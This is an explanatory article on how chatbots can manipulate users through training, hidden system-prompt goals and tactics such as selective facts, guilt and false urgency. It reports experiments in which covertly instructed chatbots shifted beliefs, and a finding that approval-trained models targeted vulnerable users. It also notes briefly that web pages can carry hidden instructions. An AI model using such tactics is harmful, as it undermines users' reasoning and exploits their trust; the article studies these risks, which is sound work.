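# Manipulation of users by conversational AI: beliefs, purchases and the influence of companies and governments

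## How a chatbot gets its aims

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022, and by August 2026 more than a billion people were using it every week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). People use chatbots to look things up and do their work, but also to get advice on which contract to sign, what to do about a symptom or whom to vote for. Advice can influence people's choices, so a company or government that controls a chatbot can influence very many people at once, each in a private conversation. This influence is manipulation when it works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning.

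A chatbot has an aim, in the sense that matters for its users, when its replies reliably lean towards one outcome, such as a sale, an opinion or a longer conversation, whether or not the program has wishes. Someone may have chosen that outcome and written it down, or it may have come out of training without anyone choosing it.

### Training, ratings and the system prompt

Every current chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Software has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable. After a vast number of these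 adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Developers correct this with ratings. The model writes two or more replies to the same request, people mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second program to predict those preferences. The second program then scores many new replies, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model towards the kind of reply people liked. Specialists call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another AI model can also rate replies, using written rules. In *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, Willison (2024) described OpenAI's first published rules as guidelines for the human-feedback process. Anthropic also has a rulebook for its Claude models, and Askell and Carlsmith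 write in *Claude’s Constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

Training on people's ratings can give a model aims that nobody intended. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a worse case from Williams and colleagues, who found that models trained to win people's approval learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

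The operator is the business or body that deploys the model as a chatbot, for instance on an airline's website. It steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the software places before the user's first message. The model processes the instructions and the conversation as one continuous text, and its training has taught it to give the instructions priority. An operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of a single sentence that began "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to" and went on to name the option the operator favoured. Nine open-source models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without the sentence and in 54.1% with it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in 2.1% of replies or less, whatever the instructions. How well such a sentence works therefore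 depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Who can shape a reply, and where

Advertisers and governments have a stake in what a chatbot replies, as do its developer, operator and users. Advertisers pay to reach users. Governments can bind the other parties by law, run their own chatbots, or publish text for models to absorb. One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the model behind ChatGPT, operates the chatbot and sells the advertising in it.

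Instructions from these parties can conflict, and developers train their models to rank them. OpenAI puts its own instructions first, the operator's second and the user's third (its documents call the operator the "developer"). Askell and Carlsmith compare the operator to a business owner who takes on staff from an agency. The agency's code of conduct comes first, and users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. Within those limits, the model should follow even odd instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Their example is an airline that tells its chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. The customer cannot tell from the chatbot's silence whether the airline has that reason or a less respectable one.

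Training data is the earliest point of control over a chatbot and the hardest to see. The developer selects the text, but governments, marketing firms and anyone else who publishes in quantity can get words into it. Users see none of this text, and seeing it would help them little because a reply can rarely be traced to particular documents.

Users can read the rules behind the ratings if the developer publishes them, but they cannot see the raters or their scores. A chatbot's behaviour can also differ from the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons: training may lag behind the rules, may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and can never cover every situation.

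Users normally cannot see the system prompt. Anthropic shares the prompts for its own chatbot, while other developers keep theirs private, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Many chatbots also run outside the developers' own products. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that use third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but the promise covers only its own products, not those of a phone company that pays to use the same model.

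Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The software adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, so whoever wrote those pages influences the reply. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions in such material as information, not as commands. This guards against pages with hidden instructions but does much less against pages that are merely slanted. Users often get links to the pages behind an answer, but not to those the search left out.

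A chatbot's memory is a store of notes about the user from earlier conversations, such as their job, a diagnosis or a worry about money. Software adds some of these notes to the model's input before it replies, so a remark from March can affect a recommendation in June. Some products let users read and delete the notes, but it is harder to find out which notes were added for a given reply and how they affected it.

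Advertisements are the channel most visible to users. OpenAI labels the ads in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answers and says they do not influence the answers. It chooses them based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, the user's other activity in ChatGPT. Operators who promote a product through the system prompt do not label the promotion.

### Companions

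Memory matters most in companions, which are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support over many conversations. General assistants serve this purpose far more often than specialised ones. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 83% of the Americans it classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI, a service that offers characters to talk to.

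Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots and a quarter used them daily, while 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but it included people who had only used a chatbot for amusement. A fifth of that 27% had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 35% of adults have tried a companion app and 8% use one frequently. The 8% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 4%, and Pew's sample was five times as large.

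The numbers are higher among young people. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 77% of American teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and in most of the countries these users were more likely to give the relationship a middling rating than a high or a low one.

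### One question, two replies

An invented example shows how a hidden goal can influence a chatbot's answer without any false statement. A phone company with a chatbot on its website sells two contracts. Basic costs $15 a month for 15 gigabytes of data, and the customer can leave with 30 days' notice. Plus costs a fixed $32 a month for unlimited data and roaming in 40 countries, with a 24-month commitment. A customer tells the chatbot that they use about 8 gigabytes a month and rarely travel, and asks which contract to take.

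With no goal in the system prompt, the chatbot might reply, "Basic covers what you describe, since you use 8 gigabytes and it gives you 15. Plus would cost you $17 a month more, or $408 over the 24 months, and you couldn't leave early. It would add unlimited data and roaming."

Now the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the chatbot to sell Plus. The reply becomes: "Plus gives you unlimited data, so you never have to keep an eye on how much you use. You also get roaming in 40 countries and a price that stays fixed for 24 months. Basic stops at 15 gigabytes, and many people find that their data use grows."

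Every sentence in both replies is true, but the sales reply leaves out the price and presents the tie-in as a guarantee and a 15-gigabyte limit as a danger to someone who needs 8. Fact-checking would not catch this slant. The customer could see it by comparing the two replies, but receives only one. A shop assistant on commission might say much the same, and philosophers disagree about where salesmanship ends and manipulation begins.

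Researchers can compare a model's recommendations with and without an assigned goal. Jiang and colleagues first gave a model each choice 20 times with no goal, noted which option it clearly favored, and then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

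### Reading the experiments

Surveys are a poor guide to how a model's words affect people. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but as Gault reported, its researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

Random assignment avoids this difficulty by letting chance decide which participants talk to which chatbot. Each group then has roughly the same mix of lonely and sociable, trusting and wary people, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the chatbot or luck. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to one of six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, a benign hidden goal or none, and in each case it either did or did not adapt its replies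 to the participant's personal profile. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges with the chatbot.

The participants whose chatbot had no hidden goal serve as a control group. They show how much people's ratings change without a hidden goal, since ratings change after almost any conversation. If belief rises by 12 points with a hidden goal and by 5 points without one (invented figures), the goal accounts for 7 points.

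A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Jiang and colleagues' models went from pushing the operator's option in 13.9% of replies to pushing it in 54.1%, a rise of 40.2 percentage points, or nearly fourfold. A 40% rise would have taken the rate only to about 19.5%.

Some researchers report odds ratios instead, which are easy to misread. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 20 of 100 people in the control group choose the worse phone contract, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 50 of 100 choose it in the group with the hidden goal, their odds are 50/50, or 1. The odds ratio is therefore 4, although the number of people who chose badly grew only two and a half times, by 30 percentage points. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares when the outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common.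 Jiang and colleagues mention an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold. From a starting point of 20%, an eightfold rise in the odds would bring the share to about 67%, whereas an eightfold rise in the number of people would bring it to an impossible 160%.

Some chance error always remains, so careful researchers give a range with each result, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. If the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. For Pew's whole sample, the range is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

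Confidence intervals don't protect against a researcher who measures many outcomes and reports only the one that came out well. If a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, and each test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one outcome will appear to show an effect. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers file a dated plan before they collect data. The plan states their hypotheses, the number of participants and the analysis they will run, so readers can later compare it with the published result.

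## What counts as manipulation and how it is measured

Manipulation lies somewhere between two kinds of influence that are easier to define. Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and evidence that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion means leaving them only one option they could sensibly take, as a robber with a gun does. Rational persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that both are open, in that the person being influenced usually knows what the other person is doing.

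Deception means causing a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat it as one of several ways to manipulate someone, because a manipulator can also influence desires and emotions, or arrange true facts so that they suggest the wrong conclusion.

Nudges are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They defend such nudges partly on the ground that nobody can present options neutrally, since some food has to be at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responds that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way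 to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Susser and colleagues consider some nudges manipulative and others not. A nutrition label is not, because it is open and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it works through a bias that customers don't notice, although the benefit may justify it.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" in 2017. Shen and colleagues explain it as a digital experience personalised to each user's habits of thought. A cafeteria shelf is the same for every customer, but one that rearranged itself for each customer and learned from what they took would be a hypernudge. A chatbot comes close to this in any ordinary conversation, because it composes each reply in response to what the user has just written.

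### Four accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried. Secrecy matters on this account because people who know someone is trying to influence them can allow for it. People who find out only afterwards feel "played".

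However, some manipulation seems completely open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt this openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That is hard to believe of the father, because he doesn't hide anything and his strategy works.

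Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make them fall short of these ideals. This account can cover an open guilt trip as well as a lie, because a person can feel misplaced guilt even when they see exactly what is going on.

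Philosophers who share this approach disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's original version used the manipulator's ideals. The father in Barnhill's example thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so on that version he is not manipulating her. Others apply an objective standard, and Barnhill adds that the lapse must typically be against the target's interests. The choice matters for chatbots because it is unclear which emotions, if any, a language model regards as fitting.

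Nagging is a difficulty for Noggle's original account. A parent who gives in to the tenth request for a new phone may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. Cases like this suggest that manipulation can be a kind of pressure, stronger than argument and weaker than coercion. In a medical example that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave in 1986, a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. They still need a separate account of tricks, and defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain what the two have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both involve a mistake. The victim of a trick comes to believe or feel the wrong thing, while the victim of pressure acts against their own better judgement. In his entry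 on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether pressure works that way.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the wish to show people their reasons does not explain the choice of method. The manipulator uses whatever works. One of his examples, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes. On Klenk's view, she manipulates them even though everything she tells them is true and relevant. Klenk acknowledges that this demanding standard risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

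### The accounts applied to four cases

Suppose a chatbot shows an advertisement for running shoes, clearly labelled as sponsored, and the user buys a pair. A phone company's chatbot recommends the company's Plus contract using only true statements. A companion chatbot answers "good night" with "I'll just sit here on my own, then." A health coaching chatbot, whose user has asked it to push hard, writes, "You promised your daughter you'd run this race. Get your shoes on."

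| Is it manipulation? | Labelled advertisement | True but selected facts | Guilt at goodbye | Requested coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless it secretly exploits a weakness | Yes, if the customer can't easily discover the sales goal | Only if the user misses the tactic | No, the user set it up |
| Faulty mental state | Only if it creates a false belief or an unreasonable desire | Yes, it draws attention away from what matters | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Only if it exaggerates |
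| Pressure | No | No | Yes | Yes, by request |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if chosen only because it sells | Yes, if chosen only because it sells | Yes, if chosen to prolong the chat | No, if chosen to remind users of their own reasons |

The label on the advertisement shows that someone paid for it, but not why it appeared at that moment. If the software chose to advertise shoes because the user had just confessed to feeling fat, the method is hidden despite the label, and even Susser and colleagues could call that manipulation.

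The Plus recommendation exerts no pressure, since nothing unpleasant happens to a customer who picks Basic, but it can count as manipulation under each of the other three accounts. Noggle's fits best, because the reply draws the customer's attention to a data limit they will probably never reach and away from a price they would pay every month.

The hidden-influence account gives an odd result for the companion. A user may recognize exactly how the message is meant to keep them talking and still stay for another twenty minutes. Under this account, the user's awareness makes the message a poor example of manipulation, even though it worked.

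The coach example raises a different question, because influence can be manipulative without being wrong. The Stanford entry gives the hypothetical case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Many people would excuse the friend but still think an honest method would have been better, if there was one. The runner's case is easier to defend because the runner chose the method as well as the goal. But the runner gave permission to be pushed about running, not to be sold a premium subscription in the same tone.

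Philosophers often say manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

### Systems without intentions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and it is disputed whether a language model can intend anything. Often this dispute doesn't matter. If an operator writes "sell Plus" into the system prompt, the operator has the intention and uses the chatbot to carry it out.

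Cases in which nobody chose the tactic are hard to classify. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones lead people to buy more or stay longer. It might end up with tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had picked them. One response is that manipulation never required intention. Another is that it does, so what the algorithm does needs a different name. Some philosophers take a middle position, that machines manipulate in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent such results. The philosopher Marcia Baron applies a similar standard to people, arguing that it is enough for a manipulator to want a result and be reckless about how they get it.

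Klenk defines manipulation by function instead of intention. Making a subscription hard to cancel, for example, has the function of keeping customers, which explains the design even if no employee meant to trap anyone. This approach seems the most useful for chatbots because it focuses on something researchers can examine. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one that would have been chosen to show people their reasons. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes close to this by comparing a model's recommendations with and without an assigned goal, provided that the model gives fair advice without one.

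### Measuring attempts and effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) developed a way to count manipulation. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. Process harm is the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, which is a harm even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

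As a proxy for process harm, they measured the model's propensity, meaning the share of its replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
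- false urgency or scarcity

For outcome harm they measured efficacy, or how many people changed their beliefs or acted after the conversation.

The nine studies had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant dealt with one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements. They rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again.

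Participants were randomly assigned to one of three ways of learning more. About a third had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as persuading them to choose the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. Another third talked to a chatbot with a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. The control group turned over information cards with no AI involved. These cards were also slanted, and in finance, for example, they gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

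Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the side that the chatbot or the cards were promoting. Participants then had the chance to act. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a small bonus, as a donation, an investment or payment for a trial of the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. These are the shares of people who changed or acted, calculated from the study's counts:

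| Outcome | Slanted cards | Chatbot with covert goal | Chatbot told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
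| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both chatbots outperformed the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. In finance, both outperformed the cards on every measure except requests for an adviser. In health, the chatbot told to use cues reversed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but the chatbot given only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards, 50% against 58%. That last difference is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93).

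The cards probably account for much of this. The health cards were reviews by a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. When the chatbot had only a covert goal, participants also rated it less knowledgeable in health than in public policy (2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3) and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

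The same caution applies to finance, where the results look most alarming. For the chatbot told to use cues, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.76, far larger than in health, because the finance cards persuaded hardly anyone. The chatbot strengthened the beliefs of a smaller share of people in finance (49%) than in health (59%).

Every chatbot in the study had a goal, so the study shows what a goal-driven conversation adds to slanted reading but cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of having a conversation. A change of mind also does not amount to harm. The chatbot argued for the safe fund in some conversations and the risky one in others, and some people may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

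The participants' ratings also give some evidence of whether the influence was hidden. Participants rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. In policy and finance, the average scores were between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, although the chatbot had argued for one side throughout. Instructing it to use manipulative cues lowered the score only slightly. In health, the averages were about 2.5, so participants there seem to have been more suspicious.

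Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in fewer than half of their comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay in policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons pool the chatbot and card groups, they show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole procedure, but not that a chatbot influences people more in one country than in another.

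### Why counting cues is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations. The chatbot told to use them did so in 30.3% of its replies, most often by appealing to fear, disparaging an out-group or appealing to guilt. The chatbot given only a covert goal used them in 8.8%. A second language model played the user in another set of conversations, which also included a chatbot with no covert goal. The rate was 1.9% for that chatbot, which only helped with the decision, 22.3% for one with a covert goal and 64.5% for one told to use cues. Simulated users evidently draw out more cues than real ones do. Still, the gap between 1.9% and 22.3% suggests that a covert goal is enough to make a chatbot use cues without being told to.

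More cues did not reliably mean more influence. In public policy, the explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of cues but had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Across all three domains, the instructions made a significant difference in only three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the sources around them. No individual cue was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so they do not prove that appeals to guilt make people less likely to change their beliefs. A chatbot may appeal to guilt when the user is already resisting.

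The counts are uncertain because a language model did the counting. It was right on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones. When experts in manipulation judged a small number of difficult replies, their agreement with the model scored 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with laypeople was slightly worse than chance. If people can't agree on whether a reply contains an appeal to guilt, a figure like 8.8% depends heavily on who or what is judging.

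Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and effects in their experiment with hidden goals, which supplied the conversations for PUPPET, their taxonomy and dataset of manipulation by chatbots. They had GPT-4o score every conversation using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive language, then compared the scores with how far each participant's belief had moved. Scores for manipulative strategies, truthfulness, fairness and similar qualities had correlations with belief change between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation, still weak at 0.14, was for an overall rating of how persuasive the chatbot was.

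Tactics may still make a difference. The scores came from automated detectors, which may have missed the tactics that mattered. Shen and colleagues also measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's advice counted the same as one who moved toward it. The changes were small, averaging 3.3 points out of 100, and the typical person's was close to zero.

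Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models were given the conversation and the participant's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual change at between 0.38 and 0.46. Part of that success may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. The models also misjudged the average change, which GPT-4o predicted would be 2.0 points and Llama 3.1 predicted would be 6.1. Adding participants' personality scores and other personal details noticeably helped only one of the four models.

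### Process and outcome

A definition based on process is practical because a developer can check a model's replies before releasing it, and because a failed attempt to frighten someone still counts. But the result depends on which tactics are on the list. The eight cues don't include omitting an important fact, so a chatbot could leave out the price of Plus in every conversation and still get a low score. Both experiments also suggest that the score would be a poor guide to how many people the chatbot influences.

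A definition based on outcomes would count the missing price as manipulation if the omission led people to buy the wrong contract. Applying it requires human participants, a suitable comparison group and a judgement about which choices are bad for the people who make them. Without that judgement, researchers cannot distinguish a manipulative chatbot from one that argues well. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm results or is likely, and ethical rules prevent researchers from causing such harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues tested small stakes for this reason, and because slight harm to each user could add up to large harm across a society.

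## Data-driven persuasion before chatbots

People worried about hidden influence long before chatbots. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the American journalist Vance Packard described how advertisers hired psychologists to find the fears and wishes behind people's purchases. Much of his evidence came from consultants who sold this research and so had reason to say it worked. In the same year, the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed messages on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, telling people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. In 1962 he admitted to the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. By then, American broadcasters had banned the technique.

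The modern version of this worry is that whoever holds enough data on people can steer them. This could be wrong because the data might reveal little about a person, messages might not change what people do, or a tailored message might work no better than an ordinary one.

### What likes reveal

The evidence is strongest for prediction. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. They recorded which of 55,814 things, such as bands, films and brands, each person had "liked" on Facebook. They then compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to go together, and used these numbers to predict the person's traits.

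The model told Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", meaning that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, it had an 85% chance of telling which was which. This does not mean that it could label 85% of all users correctly.

Personality was harder to predict from likes. Predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness to new experiences, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Kosinski and colleagues point out that when the same people take the openness questionnaire twice, their scores correlate at only 0.50. The likes therefore did nearly as well as a second test, partly because the questionnaire itself gives inconsistent results. A later review by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models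 for diagnosing personal traits*, put the correlations for the five main personality traits between 0.29 and 0.40.

These results are troubling for privacy because users could hardly have known which likes to hide. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on likes such as Britney Spears. But the study doesn't show whether knowing people's traits helps to influence them, because nobody in it received a persuasive message.

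### Small effects on very many people

The largest influence experiments on Facebook used hardly any information about individuals. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw the reminder at the top of their page, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

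Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they did not have to rely on people's own reports of whether they voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the voting reminder with pictures than among those who saw nothing. The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 because people influenced their close friends, for a total of 0.14% of the voting-age population. The 280,000 estimate is less certain, because the effect per close friend was only just outside the range that chance would produce.

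Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users whom they could match to voting records (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher with the messages, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.40) included zero. After they adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). The estimate was imprecise even with 15 million people, mainly because only 1% of users were in the group that saw neither the banner nor the stories about friends who had voted.

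Effects of this size could still decide a close election. Facebook showed its nonpartisan reminder to nearly everyone, but a platform that knew its users' politics could show it only to one side. If three million supporters of one candidate saw it and the 0.39-point effect held, the candidate would gain about 11,700 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The platform would use its data only to choose whom to remind, and everyone reminded would see the same message.

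A notorious Facebook experiment had an even smaller effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered what 689,003 users saw for one week in January 2012. For some users, software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out a share of those with negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar number of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but they counted words and did not measure mood, and people may just match the tone around them.

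The public objected mostly to the secrecy. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), a notice from the journal that published the experiment, said that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Someone who defines manipulation by its process could condemn the experiment on that ground alone, however small its effect.

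### Rankings and page design

Experiments on search engines produced much larger effects, again without any personal data. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published them in 2015, and Epstein (2023) included them in testimony to the US Senate. Participants read about the candidates in an election, said how they would vote, searched for information on an imitation search engine, and then said again how they would vote. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but some participants saw the pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw those favouring a rival first.

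In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in a past Australian election that most of them knew little about. Among the 1,400 who saw a biased ranking, the number who supported the candidate it favoured rose from 701 to 961. Epstein and Robertson divided the gain of 260 by the original 701 and called the result, 37.1%, the ranking's "vote manipulation power".

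In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this measure adds the gains of both candidates together, although anyone who rigged a search engine would favour only one. It then divides the total by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate, about half of those who saw a biased ranking. As a share of everyone who saw a biased ranking, the gain was 18.6 percentage points, half the published figure but still a lot for one search.

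The effect was smaller in a real election. During India's 2014 election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters, who knew the three main candidates well. The vote manipulation power fell to 10.6%, and Zweig calculates that the rankings won over between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. The better-known claim that rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters also comes from India, and was calculated after the researchers removed 56 people who had turned against the candidate the ranking favoured. The other well-known figure, 80%, is for moderate Republicans in the American experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig compares examining so many subgroups to throwing dice until a run of sixes turns up.

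Familiarity with the subject probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, included only people who had no strong views on the topic. Biased rankings increased the number who held the favoured opinion by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The increase on artificial intelligence was 31 people out of 246, or 12.6%.

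Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people. In the American experiment, the 120 participants who noticed it shifted at least as much as the rest. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) then tested warnings in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. A banner saying the results were biased reduced the effect from 39.0% to 22.1%, and labels on each result reduced it further, to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect.

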